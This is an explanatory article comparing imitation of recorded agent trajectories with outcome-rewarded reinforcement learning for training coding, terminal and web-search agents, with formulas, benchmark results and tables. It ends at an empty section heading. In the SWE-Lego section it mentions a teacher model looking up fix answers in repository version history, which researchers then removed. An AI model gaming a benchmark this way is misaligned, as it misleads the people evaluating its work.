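# Training AI agents by imitating recorded trajectories instead of rewarding outcomes

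## What recorded trajectories are and what it means to train without outcome rewards

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, the model writes a command, and a program called a scaffold runs it and returns the result. The model sees the result before writing its next command. The scaffold also determines which tools the model has, such as a file viewer, an editor or a command line, and ends the loop when the model submits its work or reaches the step limit.

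Developers have two main ways to make a language model better at this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories, they record another agent, usually a stronger model, doing such tasks and train their own model to reproduce the recorded actions. In outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning (RL), they let the model attempt the tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Researchers disagree about whether imitation can replace rewards on long tasks.

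Much of the appeal of a substitute for reinforcement learning (RL) is practical. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used imitation alone to train a coding agent that matched an RL-trained system at about one twenty-sixth of the cost. They describe RL as highly unstable and sensitive to its settings and even to random seeds. Some safety researchers also worry about what a model learns when only the final result of a long task counts.

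### A bug fix, turn by turn

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) gives a small example of an agent at work. A user reports a bug in a script meant to print the first ten prime numbers. The agent fixes it in five turns, counting the two commands that copy the script into a file as one turn.

| Turn | What the agent does | What the environment returns |
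|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the reported script into a new file | A listing of the file |
| 2 | Runs the script | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 |
| 3 | Notes that 4, 6, 8 and 9 are not prime, finds that the loop over possible divisors stops just short of the square root, and edits that line | A listing of the edited file |
| 4 | Runs the script again | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 |
| 5 | Goes through a checklist and submits | The session ends |

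A turn is one action and the observation that follows it. The action includes any reasoning the model writes before the command. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the instruction, then every action and observation. Real trajectories are often 32,000 tokens or longer (a token is a word or a piece of one). The horizon of a task is its length, which researchers measure in turns or in the time a skilled person would need.

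Let $o_0$ be the bug report, $a_0$ the agent's first action, $o_1$ the output of that action, and so on. Before turn $t$, the agent has the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns each possible next action $a_t$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$. This rule for choosing actions is called the policy. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

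### Training on the record

SFT takes a finished trajectory and compares it, token by token, with what the student (the model in training) would have written. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the trajectory, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions that the recorded agent wrote, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of that set. A recorded token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gives it a probability of 0.01. Lowering the loss therefore means making the recorded actions more probable. At turn 3 of the prime-number fix, the student has the bug report, the script and the wrong list in its context, and training raises the probability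 of the edit that the recorded agent made there, whether or not that edit worked.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates training agents to imitate recorded trajectories to behaviour cloning, a method from the early 1990s in which a system learns from expert demonstrations with no explicit reward signal.

The set $\mathcal{A}$ excludes the environment's output. The student reads that output as context, but the loss on those tokens is set to zero, which is called masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, argues that the model did not write those tokens, so training on them would teach it to produce a search engine's results as if they were its own choice. The guide applies the same rule to RL too.

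Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this convention in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 trajectories of command-line work, once with the mask and once without. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the smaller model scored 4.5% with the mask and 4.4% without it after SFT. After identical RL, the unmasked version scored 7.2% and the masked version 5.6%. For the larger model, the masked version stayed ahead on single attempts, 12.3% to 11.0%, but fell behind, 23.6% to 27.0%, when a task counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Gaps of one to three points in weak models are hardly enough to overturn the convention, but they suggest that learning to predict what a command will do helps prepare an agent for RL.

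Developers also mask some of the agent's own turns, so even pure imitation involves judgement about which recorded actions to copy. Golubev and colleagues drop turns that caused a formatting error. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents for hardware engineering, masks malformed tool calls and very long stretches of reasoning. It keeps turns that trigger compiler or simulation failures so that the student learns to diagnose and recover from errors.

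### Training on the result

For outcome-rewarded RL on the same bug, nobody needs a recording. The student attempts the task several times (ten, in the work of Golubev and colleagues) and a test suite grades each final fix. The outcome reward $R(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Intermediate turns earn nothing. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give the basic update, the policy gradient, which in the notation above is

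$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average reward that the policy earns, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ means an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the parameter change that would make action $a_t$ more probable. The update therefore favors every action in a successful attempt, while failed attempts contribute nothing to it.

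If we remove $R(\tau)$ from the formula and draw the trajectories from a fixed collection instead of from the policy, we get the SFT update, apart from a scaling factor. Jiang and colleagues make this point by comparing the two gradients.

In practice the plain policy gradient is noisy, and many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO grades each attempt against the student's other attempts at the same task. With $G$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

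$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R(\tau^{(i)}) - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This number takes the place of $R(\tau)$ in the update and applies to every token the student wrote in that attempt. The full method also caps how much a single update can gain from shifting the probability of any one token.

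Suppose two of ten attempts at the prime-number bug pass. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of about +2 and each failure about −0.5. Training now makes the actions in failed attempts less likely. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the task. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, dividing by $\sigma_R$ has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks that the student almost always or almost never solves. A lone success in ten gets an advantage of +3, while each of five successes in ten gets +1.

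In practice, rewards are rarely as simple as the formula. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty for long attempts. In their first stage of training, the penalty starts at ten turns and grows to a full point at forty, so a correct fix that takes 25 turns earns half a point.

### Who chooses, and how much each turn teaches

In SFT, the teacher (the model or person in the recording) chose the actions, which also determined the situations the student trains on. For example, when the student trains on the fourth turn of an attempt, the first three turns were the teacher's. In RL, the student's own actions determine the situations. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the standard terms "on-policy" for training on the student's own attempts and "off-policy" for training on outputs from an external source. Off-policy training doesn't settle what the student will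 do in situations the teacher never got into, a gap known as covariate shift.

Golubev and colleagues found a version of this gap within RL. Developers often discard attempts that exceed the model's memory limit because they assume these attempts only add noise. In this case, many of the overlong attempts came from an agent stuck in a loop. Discarding them removed the examples that would have penalised looping, which can make loops more frequent as training continues. Recordings of a competent teacher would contain few such loops.

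Imitation gives far more feedback per turn than outcome rewards do. Every token of a recorded action is a target, so a trajectory of thirty turns contains thirty worked examples. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the trajectory is. If an attempt finds the right line of the prime-number script but then gets the indentation wrong, its good turns receive the same negative advantage as its bad one. Golubev and colleagues write that updates can be noisy and inefficient when thousands of tokens share one score.

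Dense feedback also has a weakness, because the SFT loss favours the teacher's exact wording over any other. It penalises a student that would have fixed the divisor loop in a different but equally correct way, even though a test suite would usually accept either fix.

### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on imitation and rewards comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project's maintainers eventually accepted. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should keep passing. A task counts as resolved only if both kinds pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers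 screened 1,699 problems from an older, larger set, with three developers reviewing each problem. The screening removed 68% of the problems for vague descriptions or unfair tests.

The tasks are short by the standards of professional work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports annotators' estimates of how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. They estimated under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, one to four hours for about 8%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. The accepted fix changes five lines on average in the quickest group and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group. The estimates may be too low. When the evaluation organisation METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" bugs, the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

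The same tasks look longer when measured in turns. Golubev and colleagues allowed their agent 40 turns in the first stage of RL and 80 in the second. So a result on SWE-bench Verified is evidence about tasks that take tens of turns, and much weaker evidence about a project that would take a person a week.

Scores also depend on more than training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resolved 23% of the tasks in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the benchmark when the best score was 80.9%. Its reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed, and every leading model they tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The benchmark can still be used to compare two ways of training the same base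 model in the same scaffold, since both versions start with the same memorized material, but comparisons across models or scaffolds should be treated with more caution.

### Three senses of "without outcome rewards"

The claim that an agent learned without outcome rewards can have three meanings, each stricter than the last. Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

In the weakest sense, training without outcome rewards means only that the student received no reward. *SWE-smith* (2025) is typical in that it trains its students by SFT alone, on trajectories in which the teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had resolved the task. The SFT stage of *OriGent* works the same way. Its developers kept 8,447 teacher trajectories whose final changes passed the tests, and put the student through RL only afterwards. In both cases, the SFT loss includes no score, but the developers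 used test results to choose which trajectories the student trained on. This practice, called rejection sampling, is arguably an indirect form of reward.

A stricter sense requires that nobody selected the data by outcome either. Shen and colleagues come close to meeting this requirement. They gave a teacher model a randomly chosen function as a starting point and a vague instruction to fix some type of bug, then had it write up the resulting change as a request. The teacher then tried to reproduce the change from the write-up alone. The researchers ran no tests at any point in this process. They measured what share of the lines in the original change reappeared in the second attempt, and trained student models on attempts with different degrees of overlap. With up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained on attempts with no overlap did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as students trained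 on complete matches. The data was still lightly filtered, because the teacher could reject its own first attempt as irrelevant, which it did about 2% of the time.

That is good evidence that the filter matters little with this kind of data and this teacher, and it makes a strong case that selection by outcome is unnecessary. But the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, was an open-weight model that already resolved about half of SWE-bench Verified, and even its unverified attempts show a capable agent reading code, running commands and making edits. Whether the experiment also shows that outcome rewards are unnecessary altogether depends on how the teacher acquired that skill.

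The strictest sense therefore adds that the teacher did not learn from outcome rewards. People are the clearest candidates for such a teacher. Jiang and colleagues describe the classic form of SFT as training on demonstrations that experts wrote. For an agent, the equivalent would be a recording of a programmer's commands and their outputs, from the bug report to the finished fix. If the developer kept only the sessions in which the tests passed, the data would meet only the weakest of the three senses, even though no model helped make the recordings.

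## The case that imitation is enough

Supporters of imitation argue that a pretrained language model already has most of what a working agent needs. It has been trained on vast amounts of code, documentation and discussion of bugs, and it mainly lacks a way of working: find the relevant files, reproduce the problem, make an edit, check the result. Training on good recordings teaches it to apply what it learned in pretraining in this way. A developer who has such recordings can then avoid much of the work of RL, such as running live environments for thousands of attempts, designing rewards, and dealing with training runs that sometimes collapse.

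No single paper makes the whole argument, but several research groups have supported parts of it with results. Not all of them think RL is useless. Shen and colleagues, who trained the coding agent SERA by imitation, argue that imitation is enough for models that have a stronger teacher to copy, but accept that RL may be the only way forward for the very best models, which have no such teacher.

### Eighteen thousand recordings of bug fixes

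*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an open-weight model could fix real bugs after training with SFT alone. The training recipe has five steps.

1. They built runnable copies of more than 3,000 Python repositories and drew about 32,000 tasks from them. Some 18,400 are real problems, each with the fix that the maintainers merged. For the other 13,700 they planted a bug, either by having a model rewrite existing code from its description or by altering the code at random, for example by deleting a condition. The real fixes change 138 lines on average and the planted ones 19.
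2. A teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted the tasks with a limit of 100 turns. It sometimes looked up the answer in the repository's version history, so the researchers removed the parts of the history that could reveal it. In a trial on 100 tasks, about 30% of the attempts were valid, and an attempt took 62.5 turns on average.
3. They kept 14,100 attempts that passed the tests, and another 4,000 that had found the right file but failed to fix the bug.
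4. They masked actions that produced an error message, such as a request for lines beyond the end of a file. Errors from running tests or reproducing the bug were exempt, since these are part of the job.
5. They ordered the data from easy to hard, using length as the measure of difficulty. The student trained first on attempts of up to 50 turns, then added those of 50 to 70 turns, and finally those of 70 to 100.

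After training on recorded trajectories, Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, resolved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 23.2%. Most of the gain came from the trajectories themselves, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 48.8%. Error masking and training on easier tasks before harder ones added the remaining 3.8 points, mostly through masking. A model a quarter of the size improved from 7.6% to 42.2%.

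The smaller model's failures changed during training in a way that fits the idea that imitation teaches a way of working. At first, 39% of its failures came from not reproducing the bug. That problem disappeared after one pass through the data, and running out of turns became the main failure, at 35%. In later passes, the model mostly failed by looking in the wrong place or writing the wrong fix. It had learned the procedure quickly, but finding the right place and writing the right fix were harder to copy.

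By comparison, DeepSWE-32B-Preview, an agent trained by RL from the same Qwen3-32B without recorded demonstrations, resolved 42.2%. Older scores like this one may include answers that the agent found in the version history, so the fairer figure for Tao and colleagues' model is the 57.6% it scored with the history left in, which is still 15 points higher. But when each system makes 16 attempts and a separate model picks one, imitation scores 60.4% and RL scores 59.0%. This comparison is loose because the two systems use different models to pick, though the RL agent could evidently solve many more tasks than it solved on a typical attempt.

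RL without demonstrations is also a fairly weak baseline. When RL starts from a model that resolves under a quarter of such tasks, there will be many groups in which every attempt fails, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. Another model of the same size, CWM, had further pretraining, then SFT, then RL, and scored 53.9%. Tao and colleagues have shown that imitation beats RL without demonstrations and roughly matches one longer pipeline at this size, but they have not shown that RL would add nothing to their own model.

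### How much was already in the model

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about how few recordings a model needs. They collected 78 requests. Sixty came from practising developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked through the requests with GPT-5 in a command-line environment, repeating each one until it succeeded. The recordings average 42,400 tokens.

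GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, scored 45.1% on AgencyBench, whose tasks include building a board game with a computer opponent. Supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations alone raised its score to 73.5%, while training on 10,000 samples from another coding dataset raised it to only 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that autonomy comes from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than abundant ones, which they call the "Agency Efficiency Principle."

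Seventy-eight recordings can't teach a model to program, so most of the skill must have been there already. The experiment doesn't show that this skill came from pretraining, because GLM-4.5 was a finished model that its developers had built for coding and tool use. The recordings may have adjusted an existing agent more than they created one. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and the models worked on them in the same command-line environment in which the students made the recordings. On the seven other scores that Xiao and colleagues report, covering customer service, programming and scientific computing, the average rises only from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without the command-line tools, the gain is about one point.

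Shen and colleagues took 4,200 recordings and deleted the teacher's written reasoning, leaving only its commands. A student trained on the full recordings resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on the commands alone resolved 23.0%, about as many as the untrained model. The second figure comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to be noise. This complicates the idea that imitation brings out latent skill, because the commands were not enough without the reasoning that led to them.

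The other experiment, reported by NVIDIA in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), studied midtraining. This is a stage between pretraining and SFT in which a model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of specialised material. One version of a 30-billion-parameter model trained only on natural software data, such as whole repositories, code changes and build logs. Another trained on a mix in which 10% of the data was agent trajectories. After identical SFT, the natural data had added 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the mix with trajectories had added 3.8. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference is suggestive at best. If the difference holds, including agent trajectories in midtraining helps an agent more than using natural software data alone, even when a long stage of SFT follows.

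The quality of the recordings also matters a great deal. When Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5 on 260 trajectories from another collection, its AgencyBench score fell from 45.1% to 29.2%. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drop on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated version of the set of command-line tasks. When they trained Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 public trajectories, its average score across two scaffolds fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. They then had a stronger teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, solve the same tasks in reconstructed environments, and training on the new recordings raised the score to 52.1%. A recent model already has agent skills that mediocre recordings can damage, so imitation gets harder to do well as the starting model improves.

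### What reinforcement learning costs, and what it buys

The practical case rests largely on SERA, which a team of five built with 32 GPUs at Ai2, a non-profit research institute. They chose imitation partly because they could not run RL at scale. Their procedure works on any repository because it needs no tests. Shen and colleagues applied it to 121 repositories, with prompts drawn from 51 kinds of problem and a limit of 115 steps per attempt. The final model trained on about 25,000 trajectories in which the teacher, GLM-4.6, tried to reproduce its own earlier changes, and none of these had to be correct.

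The resulting 32-billion-parameter agent resolves 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. Its training may help it on this benchmark, because the teacher wrote the practice requests in the format of a sample problem from SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues state that no information about the benchmark's bugs reached the training data.

The method is inexpensive. For about $2,000, or 40 days on one GPU, it produces a better agent than earlier projects that released their data, code and model. For about $9,000, it produces an agent that matches Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model with 24 billion parameters. It can also specialise a model to one repository for about $1,300, which is enough for the student to match its teacher on the code of the web framework Django.

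The estimate that SERA is 26 times cheaper than RL applies to one RL run and to a score ten points below SERA's best. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve of score against spending to their own results and used it to estimate the cost of equalling SkyRL-Agent, an RL-trained version of Qwen3-32B that scores 39.4%. They then compared that estimate with SkyRL-Agent's cost. A more efficient RL run would shrink the ratio, and so would counting the cost of training the teacher. The same method makes SERA 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith, which also uses imitation. Much of the saving therefore comes from dropping tests and expensive teachers rather than from avoiding RL.

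Context length makes the scores even harder to compare. A coding agent's context fills up with file listings and test output, and an agent with a larger context window can keep working for longer. Shen and colleagues therefore grouped their results by context length.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B (imitation) | 49.5% | 54.2% | – |
| SkyRL-Agent (RL) | 39.4% | – | – |
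| DeepSWE-32B-Preview (RL) | 42.2% | – | – |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 50.0% | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.3% | 39.7% | 59.2% |

With a 32K context, SERA beats both RL-trained versions of Qwen3-32B and ties with Devstral-Small-2. At 64K it is five points behind Devstral, which reaches 68.0% at 256K. Shen and colleagues attribute SERA's disadvantage at longer contexts to the lack of training beyond 32K and the lack of RL, but the data can't separate these two explanations. Holding context at 32K is fair to a small team with limited memory, but it hides the differences that matter most for long tasks, which need more context.

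Many of the smaller score differences reported in this literature may not be real. Shen and colleagues tested 78 experimental conditions with three random seeds each and found that scores typically varied by 1.2 points from run to run. They estimate that reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about four seeds, but many published results use only one.

### Agents that search the web

RL is especially expensive for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, because each practice attempt runs real searches that cost money. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that such online RL "is not all you need". They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO for fifty steps, which cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes per step.

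Their alternative starts with 66,000 synthetic questions, which a model wrote by following links between obscure people, places and organisations. Proprietary models searched for the answers, and the researchers kept the 33,000 trajectories that passed their checks, including a check that the final answer was correct. They then used SFT on these trajectories to train the first version of the agent.

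The second version isn't the product of imitation alone. Zhou and colleagues had the student answer each question several times, and a strong language model scored the attempts for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst and applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$, the loss is

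$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_\theta(\tau^+) - \Delta_\theta(\tau^-)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad \Delta_\theta(\tau) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count. $\Delta_\theta(\tau)$ measures how much more probable a trajectory has become since SFT. The loss falls as $\Delta_\theta$ for the preferred attempt rises relative to $\Delta_\theta$ for the rejected one. The judge considered factual correctness, so this stage uses outcomes at least in part, and applies them to the student's own attempts. Zhou and colleagues describe DPO as an offline form of RL. Their result supports the claim that agents can be trained without live RL, which is weaker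 than the claim that they can be trained without outcome rewards.

The preference stage improved all six benchmark scores by one to four points. The finished agent beats WebExplorer-8B, an RL-trained agent of the same size, on three benchmarks and loses on the other three. The SFT-only model wins on one, ties on one and loses on four. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts, it scores 10.6% in English and 24.2% in Chinese, compared with WebExplorer's 14.6% and 31.8%.

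Whether imitation matches RL depends on which RL system it is compared with. Zhou and colleagues' table of results includes two agents before and after RL. DeepDive-9B improved only from 5.6% to 6.3% on the English BrowseComp and got slightly worse on the Chinese one. WebSailor-V2, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 24.4% to 35.3% on the English version and from 28.3% to 44.1% on the Chinese one. An imitation-trained agent that matches the results of an RL run like DeepDive-9B's may still fall well short of one like WebSailor-V2's.

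### Longer tasks and stronger models

Most of these results come from models that were modest by the standards of early 2026. The best proprietary score that Tao and colleagues list for SWE-bench Verified is 74.2%, for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, more than 20 points above their own model. By October 2026, imitation had matched the scores of late-2025 proprietary models, though in a different scaffold. Singhal and colleagues reached 74.3% with Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, using midtraining and SFT but no RL afterwards. That is below the 80.9% that the best system had reached when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. The training was extensive, using 280 billion tokens in midtraining and 100 billion in SFT.

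The same model solved only 15.7% of a benchmark of long programming tasks, confusingly also called DeepSWE, whose tasks were written from scratch. The low score doesn't by itself show that RL would have done better, since long tasks are harder for any agent. The effect of additional SFT is somewhat encouraging for imitation. Without midtraining, tripling the amount of SFT raised the score from 6.4% to 11.7%, while SWE-bench Verified rose only from 71.3% to 72.9%, so more imitation still helped on the long tasks after it had nearly stopped helping on the short ones. Singhal and colleagues also found it difficult to get clear gains from RL on top of strong SFT with their smaller model, and RL on the larger one needed too much compute. They still do not regard imitation as a replacement for RL, and they keep SFT short partly because very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

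Imitation has produced similar gains on command-line tasks. Wu and colleagues used old trajectories to reconstruct the file systems in which agents had worked, then had a teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve new tasks there. SFT on 32,000 recordings that passed automatic checks raised Qwen3.5-27B from 46.2% to 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 74.5% for the teacher. They also tested longer sessions of 5 to 15 successive requests, in which an attempt earns no further credit after its first failure. The student improved from 6.3% to 20.1% on these, compared with 39.8% for the teacher. In both tests, training closed about two fifths of the gap between student and teacher. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that SFT on recordings of one kind of exercise, reconstructing workflows, also improved a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on three outside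 terminal benchmarks.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison between the two methods in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, because they used the same starting model and drew on the same collection of synthetic tasks for both. For imitation, they had Qwen3.5 models attempt the tasks and trained Qwen3.5-27B on the successful attempts, without a stronger teacher model. For reinforcement learning, they used the popular Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm.

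| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% |
| After imitation | 47.9% | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| After RL | 49.4% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

The last column comes from a benchmark of 46 tasks that can take hundreds of steps. It gives partial credit, so 22% does not mean the agent finished a fifth of the tasks. On that benchmark and on Terminal-Bench 2, the differences between imitation and RL are within the noise. RL has a clear lead only on Terminal-Bench Hard. These results are good evidence that much of the machinery of RL is unnecessary, at least for a run of this size, although the RL run was modest and raised average reward only from about 0.11 to just above 0.14. They are much weaker evidence that outcomes are unnecessary, because an automatic check of the outcome had selected every recording.

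Imitation also requires successful trajectories to copy. Li and colleagues made their tasks harder over 15 rounds, each building on the last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that generated the tasks, solved 90% of the first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of those in the last round. The imitation results above come from the first three rounds. A developer who wants recordings of the hardest tasks being solved must find a better teacher or run many attempts that fail. Outcome-rewarded RL has the same shortage of successes.

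Most training recordings are still short. Tao and colleagues stopped their teacher at 100 turns, and the typical recording in Wu and colleagues' main collection has 14. *FACET* (2026) reports averages of 4.5 to 11.9 turns across six sets of terminal trajectories. Supporters of imitation could reasonably reply that longer recordings will solve this.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested a version of that reply by training Qwen3-8B on the same recordings cut off at different lengths. With a cutoff of 4,000 tokens, the model solved 24 Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in eight attempts. Raising the cutoff to 12,000 increased that to 29. Raising it again to 16,000 lowered the total to 26, increased training time by 43%, and led the model to carry on longer than it needed to. They attribute this to histories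 becoming more varied as a task goes on, which means a fixed number of recordings covers the later stages more thinly.

Selecting which recordings to train on helped. Dang and colleagues first trained on the short versions, then continued with only the longer recordings whose later parts were already most probable under the student model. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. But the successful runs in the main experiment averaged only 11 to 13 steps, so it is unclear whether the same selection would work for tasks that take hundreds.

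## The case that outcome rewards add what imitation cannot

Critics of imitation usually accept that it can turn a mediocre agent into a good one, but they argue that it has a limit. A student that copies a teacher should end up about as good as the teacher at best, so imitation can't produce an agent better than any that already exists. But a test suite can confirm a correct fix that no teacher has ever written. An agent that practises against such tests can also learn from its own failures, and it may find methods that appear in no recording.

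Some parts of this case have better support than others. In particular, researchers disagree about whether training on outcome rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do.

### The teacher as a ceiling

SERA follows the usual pattern, in which the student scores below the teacher it imitates. With a context of 32,000 tokens, SERA resolves 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, while Shen and colleagues report 60.8% for its teacher, GLM-4.6. A second student, which learned from the weaker GLM-4.5-Air, reached 46.6%, compared with 50.5% for its teacher.

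Size probably explains part of the gap, since the students have 32 billion parameters and the teachers 357 billion and 110 billion. A more informative result is that the two students did equally well with small and moderate numbers of recordings, but with more, the student of the weaker teacher levelled off and fell behind. We would expect this if a student eventually learns most of what its teacher can show it. This pattern is also why Shen and colleagues think the very best models may need RL.

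Their own results include a partial exception. They trained separate students, each on 8,000 recordings from a single codebase, with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, and tested each student on the SWE-bench Verified tasks from its codebase.

| Codebase | Tasks | Specialised student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Sympy | 75 | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 48.9% ± 3.1 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1% ± 7.0 | 43.5% ± 0.6 |

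These students led their teacher by only two or three tasks on Django and by fewer than two on Sympy, so it is safer to say that they matched it than that they passed it. On Sphinx the student did worse than its teacher, though its score varied a lot from run to run. Matching a model more than three times as large is still an achievement, and even 16,000 general recordings weren't enough for the student to do it on Django.

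Shen and colleagues attribute the result to the student having the codebase's conventions in its weights, while the teacher has to read the files again on every attempt. This kind of gain is useful to a company with a large private codebase, but it does little for a frontier AI developer, because the teacher could presumably gain as much from the same training.

### How an imitator can beat everyone it imitates

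Chess is a cleaner exception. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess. They did not give the models the rules, the board or the players' ratings, and trained them only to predict the next character of the record. Each model's training data excluded all games by players above a certain rating. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

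The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500, without receiving any reward for winning.

The explanation starts from what an imitator learns. If $k$ experts supply the data in equal shares, and expert $i$ plays move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, then the best possible imitator learns the average:

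$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can't beat its best expert if it picks moves with the same probabilities as its pool of experts, because it then earns the average of their rewards. The result changes when the model samples at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards its most likely moves. At a temperature near zero, it always plays its top choice, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

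Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise makes one of ten blunders, each 6% of the time. An imitator that samples moves at the rates it has learned also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always takes the most probable move finds it every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over ten different moves.

The measurements fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning from a given position by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions, presumably those where weak players blunder in many different ways. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

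The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that rating. Its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players make fewer random errors to average out. They describe the effect as removing noise, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

A coding agent could benefit in the same way if its teacher makes occasional mistakes, such as mistyping a path or forgetting a test. But imitation won't correct a mistake the teacher makes most of the time, because the mistake is then the majority choice. If the teacher fixes a bug in one attempt out of ten and edits the wrong file in the other nine, a student that always takes the most probable action will edit the wrong file too. Finding the one good attempt requires some way of checking the results.

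### Checking a result and producing one

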